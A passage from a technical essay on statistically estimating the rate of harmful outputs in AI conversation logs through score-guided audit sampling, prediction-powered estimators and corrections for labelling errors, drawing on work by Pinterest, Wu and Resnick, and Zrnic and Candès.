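Scores that are too flat do less damage and can even make a proportional plan more precise. A classifier calibrated on balanced training data would score the two groups at 0.125 and 0.992. Sampling in proportion to those scores gives a standard deviation of 0.092 points.

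This may explain the precision that Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025) achieved in *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, when they estimated the number of hate crimes among 1.46 million Swedish police reports from 2022. They drew 200 reports with probabilities proportional to a classifier's output and read them. They estimated 6,051 hate crimes with a standard error of 548. Uniform sampling would have required about 28,000 reports to be as precise. They also simulated 10,000 samples of 500 from a fully labeled dataset, and proportional sampling cut the standard error from 600 to 102.

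With perfectly calibrated scores, proportional sampling would have gained nothing. But about a third of the training examples for each classifier were positive, compared with roughly 0.5% or less of the reports. This probably inflated low scores much more than high ones, making the sampling probabilities flatter and closer to the square-root rule.

The simulated estimates also had a thick right tail, produced by samples that included a positive report with a very low score. The figure of 28,000 is less certain than the simulation results because it is based on a standard error from a single sample. If that sample missed such reports, the standard error would be too low.

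### A floor for low scores

The square-root rule depends on the harm probability at low scores, where recalibration has the least evidence. In a typical raw-score audit, none of the 198 transcripts from group A is harmful, so isotonic regression estimates a harm probability of zero for that group. The rule would then exclude group A from later audits, so the next estimate would average 0.30% and no later audit could reveal the mistake.

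Platt scaling's estimate for group A in the same audit, 0.12%, is more than twice the true value, but the resulting plan has a standard deviation of only 0.084 points. Overestimating harm at low scores is fairly safe. If the developer believed group A was as dangerous as group B, the plan would be a uniform sample, with a standard deviation of 0.178 points. If the estimate for group A were instead 10,000 times too low, the standard deviation would be 0.339 points, and it would grow without limit as the estimate approached zero.

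Recalibrated scores can also be right on average but too low for a small group of harmful conversations. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) describes the same kind of failure in database searches, where a cheap model systematically gives low scores to one kind of matching record. In a safety log, the affected group might be conversations in a language that the classifier handles poorly.

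The usual protection is a *floor*, a minimum audit probability for every transcript, however low its score. The developer can create one by spending a share $\tau$ of the budget uniformly:

$$\pi_i=(1-\tau)\,n\,\frac{\sqrt{\hat{h}_i}}{\sum_j\sqrt{\hat{h}_j}}+\tau\,\frac{n}{N}.$$

Every audit probability is then at least $\tau n/N$. The table shows the standard deviation when the recalibrated scores are correct and when they are wrongly zero for group A.

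| Uniform share $\tau$ | Floor | Highest possible weight | Standard deviation, scores correct | Standard deviation, group A put at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No limit | 0.083 | Biased: average estimate 0.30% |
| 10% | 0.00011 | 9,107 | 0.083 | 0.213 |
| 50% | 0.00055 | 1,821 | 0.087 | 0.098 |
| 100% | 0.00110 | 911 | 0.178 | 0.178 |

A uniform share of 10% removes the bias but leaves the estimate less precise than a uniform sample if the scores are badly wrong. A share of 50% loses almost no precision if the scores are right. For any log, it also keeps each audit probability at least half as large as under a uniform plan and at least half as large as under the square-root plan. The variance is therefore at most about twice that of a uniform sample, however bad the scores are, and at most about twice the best possible variance if the scores are calibrated.

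Kang and colleagues give uniform sampling a 10% share. They found that performance changed little between 10% and 50%, and that some uniform sampling was necessary to avoid catastrophic failures. Because they varied the share on synthetic data with calibrated scores, their test shows that a large share does little harm to performance, but it doesn't show that a small share is safe when scores are miscalibrated.

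Zrnic and Candès choose the uniform share that would have given the lowest variance on past data. Otherwise, they suggest a fixed value, with 0.5 as their default when labels arrive one at a time. The fixed value is safer for rare harms, because if a past audit found harmful transcripts only in group B, minimizing variance on its data would put as much of the sampling as possible in group B and set the uniform share to zero.

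The developer can also set the uniform share $\tau$ by deciding how much a single transcript may change the estimate. The highest possible weight is $N/(\tau n)$, so one harmful transcript adds at most $1/(\tau n)$ to the estimated rate. With 1,098 audits, keeping that increase below 0.2 percentage points requires a uniform share of at least 46%.

The square-root rule can also use an upper confidence limit in place of the estimated harm probability. For group A, 198 harmless labels give a limit of about 1.5%. The resulting plan has about 1,050 audits in A and 48 in B, with a standard deviation of 0.105 points. This is more cautious than the half-uniform plan, but as harmless labels accumulate, the limit falls and audits automatically move to group B.

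The floor on audit probabilities has to be applied when the sample is drawn. It then changes the actual audit probabilities, so the estimate stays unbiased. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (Zong, Zhu and Zou, 2018) instead raises small selection probabilities to a threshold in the estimator, after sampling, which amounts to capping the weights and so introduces bias.

Staff also have to review the low-scoring transcripts that the floor selects. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019), a blog post about measuring the share of bad videos, describes how reviewing the highest scores first, to remove bad content quickly, leaves mostly low-scoring videos waiting for a verdict. The post corrects for this by reweighting the reviewed videos in each score group to match the group's known size. For example, if staff reviewed only 440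 of the 880 transcripts selected from group A, each reviewed transcript would get a weight of 2,250 instead of 1,125. This works if the unreviewed transcripts are as likely to be harmful as reviewed ones with similar scores.

### Pinterest's sampling formula

Pinterest runs a system of this kind every day. Dobi and colleagues give item $j$ the sampling weight

$$w_j=C_j^{\nu}\left(s_j^{\gamma}+\varepsilon\right),$$

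where $C_j$ is the number of views that day and $s_j$ is the risk score. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly views and scores affect selection, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. Each draw picks an item with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. New items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median. The team corrects for labelling errors separately when they become large enough to matter.

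Views appear in the formula because Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to violating content. An item's contribution to the variance is proportional to $C_j^2h_j/\pi_j$, so the best audit probability is proportional to $C_j\sqrt{h_j}$, which agrees with the production setting of $\nu=1$. In a log where each transcript counts once, the best probability is proportional to $\sqrt{h_j}$.

The constant $\varepsilon$ is a very low floor. The team sets it below the smallest observed score and uses 0.000001 in its simulations. If the two-group log contained a transcript with a score of zero, adding $\varepsilon$ to the raw score would give that transcript an audit probability of about one in ten million. The estimate would remain unbiased, but if staff audited the transcript and found it harmful, the estimated rate would rise by about 1,000 percentage points.

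To set up the system for a new policy, the team starts with $\nu=1$ and runs a pilot for a few days with $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=1$. They record the number of violating items, the effective sample size and the width of the confidence interval. They then choose the smallest $\gamma$ that yields enough violating items while keeping the effective sample size above a minimum. That minimum can rule out good plans. In the two-group log, the square-root plan has an effective sample size of only about 900, but the team's formula requires about 5,000 for an interval as narrow as the one the plan achieves.

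In production, the system uses $\gamma=1$. Over a year of daily runs, it found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violating items in three policy areas as sampling by views alone, with the same number of labels. It uses 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, which is typically enough to detect relative week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%. As with the raw-score plan, the number of extra violating items alone does not measure how much precision the scores added.

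In their simulations, Dobi and colleagues generated 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% violated the policy, and drew 500 samples of 10,000 items for each value of $\gamma$. The interval at $\gamma=1$ was 46% narrower than at $\gamma=0$. It was narrower still at $\gamma=2$, but at $\gamma=4$ it was 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma=1$.

The best exponent is well above 0.5 because the simulated scores were not calibrated. From the distributions that generated them, the odds that an item with score $s$ violates the policy are

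$$\frac{h}{1-h}=\frac{0.005}{0.995}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{4.5}.$$

A score of 0.5 therefore means a 0.5% probability of harm, and a score of 0.9 means a 99% probability. At low scores, $\sqrt{h}$ grows roughly as $s^{2.25}$, so an exponent near 2 on the raw score approximates the square-root rule. A developer who recalibrates first can use an exponent of 0.5 on the recalibrated score without searching for the best one.

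This also helps to explain why the simulated score drift described earlier widened the interval without adding noticeable bias. In the severe case, the new score distributions imply that $\sqrt{h}$ grows only as $s^{0.45}$ at low scores, while the simulation kept $\gamma$ at 1. Recalibration could correct that mismatch, but it could not recover the rest of the lost precision because the degraded scores separate violating from harmless items less well.

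### Stratified importance sampling

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine strata and scores in a method known as *stratified importance sampling*, which does not require calibration. They define the strata by simple features such as predicted class or image brightness. Within each stratum, the sampler picks items with probability proportional to a power of an uncalibrated score, and inverse weights correct for the unequal probabilities.

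The table gives the relative efficiency, which is 1 for a uniform sample.

| Data | Labels | Strata alone | Scores alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| CIFAR10 | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Proprietary data, 0.44% errors | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
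| Proprietary data, 0.44% errors | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The combination was less efficient than scores alone on CIFAR10 with 750 labels and on the proprietary data with 2,500, though both differences are well within the simulation error. The clearest shortfall was on the smaller digits dataset mentioned earlier. On MNIST, the combination was also less efficient than an adaptive method that updates its sampling probabilities as labels arrive. The adaptive method's efficiency was 10.31 with 100 labels and 12.82 with 1,400, compared with 8.97 and 9.27 for the combination.

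Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that combining stratification with scores beats using scores alone if the gain from removing the variation between strata outweighs the loss from moving labels away from strata that would have received more under scores alone.

They allocate labels by size because the best allocation depends on how much outcomes vary within each stratum, which is unknown before labelling. Calibrated scores can be used to estimate this variation. If each stratum is a group of size $N_g$ with a constant harm probability $h_g$, the best number of audits in each group is proportional to $N_g\sqrt{h_g(1-h_g)}$, which is called *Neyman allocation*. In the two-group log, this rule assigns 910 audits to A and 188 to B and gives a standard deviation of 0.080 points, compared with 0.154 for allocation by size. The standard deviation is also slightly lower than under the square-root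 plan, because the number of audits in each group no longer varies.

Low scores still need care when the sample is stratified. Waldetoft and colleagues also divided the Swedish reports into predicted hate crimes and all others, and read 100 from each group. They found 60 hate crimes in the first group and none in the second. This gave an estimate of 4,618 (standard error 263), well below the 6,051 from proportional sampling. They point out that the standard error is probably too small, because the second group contributed nothing to it.

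### Robust sampling

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, developed a method for choosing how much to trust the scores. The method moves from a score-based plan $\pi$ towards a uniform one along a path, and a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 gives the position on that path. On the linear path, $\rho$ is the uniform share $\tau$. On the geometric path, which worked best in their comparison, the audit probability is proportional to $\pi_i^{1-\rho}$. If the starting plan is proportional to the calibrated score, setting $\rho = 1/2$ on the geometric path gives the square-root rule.

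The obvious way to choose $\rho$ is to minimize the estimated variance, but this cannot correct errors in the estimates that produced the plan. If the developer sets the audit probabilities by the square-root rule, the same harm estimates will always imply that the plan is already optimal. Li and colleagues therefore minimize the variance under the worst plausible errors. For a Horvitz–Thompson estimate, their criterion is

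$$\min_{\rho}\;\max_{\|e\|\le c}\;\sum_i\frac{\hat{h}_i+e_i}{\pi_i^{(\rho)}},$$

where $e_i$ is a possible error in the harm estimate for transcript $i$ and $c$ limits the overall size of the errors. A larger $c$ moves the plan closer to uniform. They choose $c$ by cross-validation, which tests different values on labels held back for the purpose.

The experiments combined labels with model predictions to produce the estimates. On a survey about the 2020 US presidential election, score-based sampling was worse than uniform sampling when little data was available to estimate the model's errors. The robust method did at least as well as both, and moved away from uniform sampling as the error estimates improved. Further experiments used GPT-4o's stated confidence scores on three text-labelling tasks, including estimating the share of news headlines with misinformation. The robust method was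 essentially never worse than uniform or score-based sampling, and sometimes much better than both.

The theoretical guarantee holds only for large samples, and Li and colleagues warn that a bad choice of $c$ can leave the plan too close to uniform or too far from it. Choosing $c$ is especially difficult when harm is rare, because the choice relies on an initial set of labels. A uniform sample of 200 transcripts from the two-group log would include a harmful one from group A only about one time in ten, so cross-validation would usually have no evidence that transcripts with low scores can be harmful. On the geometric path, an audit probability of zero also stays zero until the path reaches the uniform end, so a developer who uses it still needs to use part of the budget for uniform sampling to guarantee a minimum audit probability.

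## Using the calibrated score as a prediction beside the weights

So far, the score has only determined which transcripts staff audit, and the estimate has come entirely from audit labels and inverse weights. A recalibrated score also predicts harm for every transcript, including those nobody audited. The developer can average these predictions over the log without weights, or combine them with the weighted audit in the *augmented estimator*.

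### Averaging the predictions

The first method applies the recalibration function to every score in the log and takes the mean. In the two-group log, averaging the correct harm probabilities of 0.0005 and 0.3 over the whole log gives 0.3495%, the true rate.

The result is only as accurate as the recalibration. From the same typical audit under the raw-score plan, isotonic regression gives an average of 0.30% and Platt scaling gives 0.42%, because they treat group A differently. Averaging over a million transcripts does not reduce this uncertainty, because an error in the recalibration curve affects every transcript with the same score.

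Wu and Resnick (2024) find in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that, for a single dataset, a classifier has little use beyond choosing which items to label. It becomes more useful when there are more datasets to measure. A developer who audits in January can score the February log and apply the January calibration curve to estimate February's harmful-output rate without new audits. This works only if the relation between score and harm has not changed.

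### What has to stay the same

Wu and Resnick divide the task into two phases. In the calibration phase, the analyst uses labels from a sample of a base dataset to estimate how scores relate to harm in that dataset. In the extrapolation phase, the analyst assumes that part of this relation also holds in a target dataset, which has scores but no labels.

Averaging calibrated scores assumes a *stable calibration curve*, meaning that a transcript with a given score is as likely to be harmful as before. The main alternative assumes *stable class-conditional densities*, meaning that harmful transcripts have the same distribution of scores as before, and so do harmless ones. Fitting a *mixture model* to the new scores then gives the harm rate that best reproduces their distribution.

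The two assumptions can lead to very different estimates. Suppose that group B doubles to 20,000 transcripts in the next log of a million. With a stable curve, the estimated rate rises from 0.35% to 0.65%. Under the alternative, group B still contains 85.8% of harmful transcripts and 0.70% of harmless ones, so the rate $r$ must satisfy

$$0.858\,r+0.0070\,(1-r)=0.02,$$

which gives about 1.52%. If group B instead shrinks to 5,000 transcripts, the stable curve gives 0.20%, while the alternative gives a negative number, which the analyst would have to report as zero.

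The right choice depends on what changed. If more users raise suspicious topics but the deployed model handles each topic as before, the curve may well be stable. If instead the model produces more harmful output of the same kinds as before, the alternative is more plausible. Wu and Resnick simulated both situations with a strong and a weak classifier, using up to 2,000 labels from the base dataset. In the first two rows of the table, the true rate rose from 20% to 60%.

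| What stayed stable | Classifier | True rate in target | Average of calibrated scores | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional densities | Strong | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Class-conditional densities | Weak | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

A wrong assumption causes less error when the classifier is strong, because its scores nearly determine the labels. With a weak classifier, the average calibrated score barely changed when the true rate tripled.

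Both assumptions can also fail together. Suppose a new release of the deployed model is harmful in 60% of group B instead of 30%, but the classifier scores its transcripts the same as before. The true rate is now 0.65%, and both methods still give 0.35%. Old calibration is therefore a poor basis for comparing releases, since the comparison is meant to detect this kind of change.

Wu and Resnick also estimated the share of toxic comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube for each week of 2022. Crowdworkers labelled about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, and the scores came from Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier. The choice of assumption affected the estimates far more than sampling error did. Towards the end of the year, it determined whether Twitter/X or Reddit appeared more toxic.

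In May 2022 the classifier changed and began to give many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick fitted a second calibration curve by running the new version on the comments they had already labelled. The average of calibrated scores stayed fairly steady through the change, while the uncalibrated average and the mixture model's estimate dropped sharply. They take this as one reason to prefer the stable-curve assumption for toxicity.

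They suggest either repeating the estimate with a second, independent classifier and favouring the assumption under which the two classifiers agree, or labelling a sample from one target dataset to see which property stayed the same. The second check is more direct, but for rare harms it is limited by the shortage of harmful transcripts at low scores.

### Pinterest's surrogate for experiments

Pinterest uses averages of calibrated scores to measure how product experiments affect what people see. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, describe the system, which covers about 100 experiments a day. It sorts scores into buckets and estimates the share of matching content in each bucket from the company's daily sample, which a language model labels. For a segment $S$, such as the users in one arm of an experiment, the estimate is

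$$\hat{\theta}(S)=\sum_b c_b(S)\,\hat{h}_b,$$

where $c_b(S)$ is the share of the segment's views that fall in bucket $b$ and $\hat{h}_b$ is the bucket's estimated rate across the whole platform. Only $c_b(S)$ differs between segments, and the system computes it from the logs, so a new experiment needs no new labels.

In one experiment, the company filtered out items scoring at least 0.70 for one category. Labelled samples from each arm showed the category's share of views falling from 3.61% to 2.91%. The surrogate showed a fall from 3.81% to 2.78%, nearly one and a half times as large. For a second category, the labelled samples showed a fall from 1.32% to 1.01%, and the surrogate showed a fall from 1.36% to 0.87%. Xu and colleagues write that every surrogate estimate lay within the 95% interval from the labelled samples, but the 0.87% estimate is below its interval of 0.91% to 1.11%.

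Sampling error could explain much of the discrepancy, but both errors exaggerated the filter's benefit. One possible reason is that the filter and the surrogate use the same score. If users who like a filtered category receive lower-scoring items of the same kind instead, the surrogate assigns those items the platform-wide rate for their scores. A developer who blocks high-scoring replies and then measures the improvement with the same classifier also risks overstating it.

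The surrogate does well at detecting small shifts. In another experiment, labelled samples gave 3.83% and 3.67% in the two arms, a difference that could easily be chance. The surrogate's daily estimates were consistently lower in the treatment arm, by 0.16 percentage points on average, and a test on the daily differences was highly significant. However, that test uses the same curve $\hat{h}_b$ in both arms, so it shows that the mix of scores shifted, which implies a real fall only if the curve holds in both arms.

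Across about 300 comparisons, the surrogate's 95% interval contained the estimate from labelled samples 92% of the time. Xu and colleagues found the shared curve adequate for comparing countries but warn that it can bias estimates for topics. For example, at the same score, an art image may be more likely to be AI-generated than a home décor image. Safety logs can have the same problem. In the earlier example, 50% of group B's medical transcripts and 10% of its others were harmful, but a shared curve would assign 30% to both.

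### Correcting the predictions with the audit

The augmented estimator also starts from the average prediction, then uses the audit to correct it. If $f_i$ is the predicted harm probability of transcript $i$, the estimator is

$$\hat{\theta}_{aug}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{a_i\,(y_i-f_i)}{\pi_i}.$$

The second term is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the average prediction error. We calculate the difference between the label and the prediction for each audited transcript, then multiply it by the inverse weight to account for all the transcripts that the audited one represents.

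With recorded audit probabilities, the estimator is unbiased for any predictions fixed before the draw. Since $a_i/\pi_i$ averages to 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{\theta}_{aug}\big]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-f_i)=\theta.$$

The predictions cancel, so bad calibration costs only precision. The table shows this for the two-group log with 1,098 audits under the square-root plan.

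| Prediction | For group A | For group B | Average prediction | Average correction, points | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Horvitz–Thompson) | 0 | 0 | 0% | +0.350 | 0.083 |
| Raw score | 0.002 | 0.9 | 1.098% | −0.749 | 0.090 |
| Platt scaling, typical audit | 0.0012 | 0.3 | 0.419% | −0.070 | 0.081 |
| Correct harm probability | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 0.350% | 0 | 0.081 |

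In every row, the average prediction and the average correction add up to the true rate of 0.3495%, apart from rounding. The raw scores make the estimate less precise than using no predictions, because a prediction of 0.9 in group B is a worse guess than zero, but recalibration removes this loss of precision.

The proof does not cover predictions fitted to the labels of the same audit. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) shows that such predictions can introduce a bias, which becomes negligible in large samples. Cross-fitting the curve removes the bias completely. If the analyst fits isotonic regression to all the audit labels with inverse weights, the weighted errors add up to zero, and so the correction is zero. The augmented estimate is then the average of the calibrated scores, so the two methods in this section give the same estimate.

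### Why a perfect prediction helps so little

The variance of the augmented estimator, again with independent draws, is

$$\text{Var}\big(\hat{\theta}_{aug}\big)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-f_i)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i}-1\right).$$

For a transcript with harm probability $h_i$, the expected squared error of the prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_i-f_i)^2\big]=h_i(1-h_i)+(h_i-f_i)^2.$$

Recalibration can reduce only the second term. The first remains even if the prediction equals the harm probability exactly, because the label is still either 0 or 1. Without predictions, the expected squared error would be $h_i$. A perfectly calibrated prediction multiplies it by $1-h_i$, which is 0.7 in group B and 0.9995 in group A.

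Under the square-root plan, group A accounts for about four fifths of the variance, and the prediction barely reduces that part, so the standard deviation falls only from 0.083 to 0.081 points. Predicting 0.0005 for all 990,000 transcripts in group A does not help find the 495 that the classifier missed.

The prediction also doesn't remove the misleadingly low estimates. When the 880 audits in group A find no harm, the correction subtracts the 0.05 percentage points that the prediction had added, and the estimate is again about 0.30%. This still happens about 64% of the time.

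A classifier that ranks transcripts better would help much more. Suppose a new classifier picks out 9,900 transcripts in group A that contain 396 of the group's 495 harmful ones. A square-root plan based on three groups then gives a standard deviation of 0.052 points without predictions. Perfect predictions lower it to 0.049, so most of the benefit comes from better choices of which transcripts to audit.

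### When the audit probabilities are estimates

If nobody recorded the selection, the analyst has to divide by an estimate $\hat{\pi}_i$. For predictions that do not depend on the audit labels, the average error becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{\theta}_{aug}\big]-\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-f_i)\left(\frac{\pi_i}{\hat{\pi}_i}-1\right).$$

Among transcripts with the same features, the first factor averages to zero if the predictions are right, and the second is zero if the audit probabilities are right. Either condition is enough, a property called *double robustness*. When the predictions and audit probabilities both come from fitted models, van der Laan and van der Laan note that the guarantee holds only in large samples.

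How well the augmented estimate corrects for wrong weights depends on the accuracy of its predictions. The analyst who computed weights from recalibrated scores, although the sample had been drawn using raw scores, got a Horvitz–Thompson estimate that averaged 1.10%. With correct predictions, the augmented estimate would have averaged 0.35% despite the wrong weights. It would have averaged 0.14% with Platt scaling's slightly wrong prediction for group A, and −1.30%, an impossible rate, with the raw scores as predictions.

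Double robustness does not protect against selection that depends on information missing from the log. In the earlier example, staff skimmed group B and favoured harmful transcripts. Predictions fitted to those audit labels are wrong for the same reason as the weights, and the estimate for the log stays at 0.65%.

### Prediction-powered and active inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines predictions for a large dataset with labels for a uniform sample of it. Zrnic and Candès's method, active statistical inference, uses the augmented estimator with unequal selection probabilities. They show that it reduces to the prediction-powered estimator when the sample is uniform. Van der Laan and van der Laan trace the estimator to 1994 work on missing data, and note that survey statisticians had equivalent formulas as early as 1976.

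With 1,098 audits and correct harm probabilities, the two-group log gives these standard deviations, in percentage points:

| | Without predictions | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | 0.178 | 0.154 |
| Square-root plan | 0.083 | 0.081 |

Predictions help more with a uniform sample, which has only about 11 audits in group B and so leaves the rate there very uncertain.

A popular refinement called PPI++ multiplies all predictions by one number, chosen to minimize the estimated variance. Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that in large samples this is equivalent to recalibrating with a straight line. In the two-group log, multiplying the raw scores by about one third lowers the standard deviation from 0.090 to 0.081 points. Van der Laan and van der Laan also prove that isotonic regression gives the lowest variance in large samples among all adjustments that keep the order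 of the scores. Both proofs assume a uniform sample.

Other applications show much larger gains. Zrnic and Candès used a Pew survey to estimate public approval of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messaging after the 2020 election. Active inference needed over 85% fewer labels than a plain uniform sample for Biden and over 70% fewer for Trump. It needed about 25% fewer than a uniform sample that also used predictions. For the relation between age and income in census data, the savings against these two baselines were about 80% and over 60%. Approval is common and closely tied to party affiliation, so predictions remove much of its variance, which they can't do for rare harms.

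Their default sampling rule for yes-or-no outcomes also works poorly for rare harms. It selects items in proportion to $2\min(p,1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. For small $p$ this equals $2p$, so the rule samples in proportion to $p$ instead of following the square-root rule. In the two-group log, with correct probabilities and half the budget used for uniform sampling, the augmented estimate has a standard deviation of 0.091 points.

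### Auditing one transcript at a time

Several papers study audits in which each label can influence which item is labelled next. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) uses a correction of this kind to estimate a model's average loss and chooses items according to the error that remains after the predictions. In *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026), the sampler picks each item from all those still unlabelled and updates the predictions after every label. Both estimators stay unbiased because they use the selection probability that applied at each step.

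More adaptation does not always produce better estimates. Wu and colleagues' method was more precise than a plain uniform sample on five of seven datasets and clearly less precise on the other two. On three of the six datasets where they could update the model, the updates made its predictions worse.

Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran the Pew experiment and found slightly narrower intervals when sampling ignored the model's uncertainty. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found uniform sampling competitive. These results probably do not apply to a safety log, where harm probabilities vary by a factor of hundreds and the square-root plan halves the standard deviation.

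The test closest to a safety log is one that Wu and colleagues ran on 142,404 card transactions, 223 of them fraudulent. With about 3,560 labels, the 95% intervals from three methods that used a model to choose which transactions to label contained the true rate only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform sampling. The model had given 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples missing these cases produced estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow. This is the same failure as in the two-group log, and it occurred even though half of the sampling weight was uniform.

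Intervals that do not rely on a normal approximation may be safer. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) constructs intervals that hold simultaneously at every point in an audit, so a developer can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. The guarantee requires a minimum audit probability but no calibration of the language models that guide the audit. On human preference votes from Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 labels to reach an interval width of 10 percentage points, compared with about 1,100 for the robust sampling method described earlier. An interval that wide would be useless for a harmful-output rate of 0.35%, however, and a much narrower one would require far more audits of low-scoring transcripts.

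## Errors in the audit labels, and what a published rate should state

All the estimates so far treat the audit labels as correct. But people and judge models make mistakes in both directions, and a wrong label gets the same inverse weight as a right one. If a reviewer in the raw-score audit wrongly labels one group A transcript harmful, its weight of 5,000 raises the estimated rate by 0.5 percentage points. The same mistake in group B adds only about 0.001 points.

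### Why false positives matter most when harm is rare

Two numbers describe how often a labeller errs. *Recall*, $q_1$, is the share of harmful transcripts that get a harmful label. The *false-positive rate*, $q_0$, is the share of harmless transcripts that get one. If both are the same for every kind of transcript, the weighted estimate averages

$$\theta_L = q_1\theta + q_0(1-\theta).$$

Its relative error is therefore

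$$\frac{\theta_L-\theta}{\theta} = q_0\,\frac{1-\theta}{\theta} - (1-q_1).$$

Missed harm can lower the measured rate by at most 100%, but false positives can raise it by any multiple, because their effect relative to the true rate grows as the true rate shrinks. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a true rate of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A million transcripts then contain 1,000 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones labelled harmful, so about half of the measured harm is false. With a recall of 90%, the measured rate is 0.19%, almost twice the true one. A labeller with these error rates overstates any true rate below about 1%.

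In the two-group log, the same labeller would raise the average estimate from 0.35% to 0.41%. Almost all the false positives come from group A, because it contains nearly all the harmless transcripts. They also increase the estimate's standard deviation under the raw-score plan from 0.158 to 0.268 percentage points. About 18% of audits contain a false positive from group A, while fewer than 9% contain a correctly labelled harmful transcript from that group. A harmful label in group A is therefore wrong about 70% of the time.

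The simplest defence is to have experts re-read every transcript labelled harmful. The raw-score audit produces about 244 of these, so the extra work is modest. If the experts label them correctly, the false positives disappear and the estimate averages 0.31%, which is too low only because the first labeller missed some harmful transcripts.

The team at Pinterest does a similar check when an alert reports an unusual change. It runs the labelling again on the same items and sends the harmful labels that most influence the estimate to policy experts. But a developer who checks only surprisingly high estimates will correct some audits and not others, which makes the audits hard to compare. A fixed rule, such as re-reading every harmful label with a weight above 1,000, avoids this.

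Pinterest's experts usually find that false positives are borderline rather than plainly innocent. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on how the written policy classifies borderline material, and a change in the policy's wording can be mistaken for a change in the deployed model.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the developer knows both error rates, solving the first equation for $\theta$ gives the true rate:

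$$\theta = \frac{\theta_L - q_0}{q_1 - q_0}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the two-group log, the measured rate of 0.4142% becomes $(0.004142-0.001)/(0.9-0.001)$, or 0.3495%.

In reality, the developer has to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from transcripts that experts have also labelled. If those estimates are independent of the measured rate, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

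$$\frac{\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}_L)+\theta^2\,\text{Var}(\hat{q}_1)+(1-\theta)^2\,\text{Var}(\hat{q}_0)}{(q_1-q_0)^2}.$$

When harm is rare, $\theta^2$ is tiny and $(1-\theta)^2$ is almost 1, so uncertainty about the false-positive rate carries over almost fully to the result. If experts check 1,000 randomly chosen harmless transcripts and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, they will find one mistake on average, and the standard error of $\hat{q}_0$ will be 0.1 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 points would take 25,000 harmless transcripts.

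Dobi and colleagues plan their validation around the number of harmless items and do not always apply the correction. As a rule of thumb, they apply it when the estimated false-positive rate is at least a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect.

### Measuring the error rates on the same design

Labelling errors probably depend on the kind of transcript. Reviewers may more often label harmless transcripts in group B as harmful, because they look suspicious, and may miss more of the harmful ones in group A, because they look innocent. The table gives an example, using audits from the raw-score plan.

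| | Group A | Group B | Whole log | Audited transcripts, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.05% | 5% | 0.085% | 3.8% |
| Recall | 60% | 95% | 90% | 95% |

The measured rate in this example averages 0.399%. With the error rates for the whole log, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the true rate of 0.3495%. With the unweighted error rates from the audited transcripts, it gives an impossible −3.7%, because most of the harmless transcripts in the audit come from group B.

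The error rates need the same inverse weights as the estimate itself. Dobi and colleagues estimate error rates by sending a random part of each daily sample to human reviewers and weighting the results by the original selection probabilities. But the weighted error rates again depend on little information. Even if experts re-read all 198 audited transcripts from group A, one false positive among them raises the estimated false-positive rate by 0.5 percentage points. Once experts have re-read the entire audit, the developer can use their labels directly instead of correcting the original ones. The correction is useful mainly when a judge model labels far more transcripts than experts can.

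A *gold set*, a fixed collection of items with expert labels, is a poor source of error rates for the formula. When Pinterest compared several labellers on such sets, a majority vote of three language-model calls had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points below that of a single professional reviewer in one policy area, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless items. If reviewers erred that often throughout the two-group log, the measured rate would be about 3%, nearly nine times the true rate. More likely, the gold set contains many borderline items and reviewers do much better on ordinary ones. Gold sets are still useful for choosing between labellers and for noticing when an updated judge behaves differently.

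### When the correction becomes unstable

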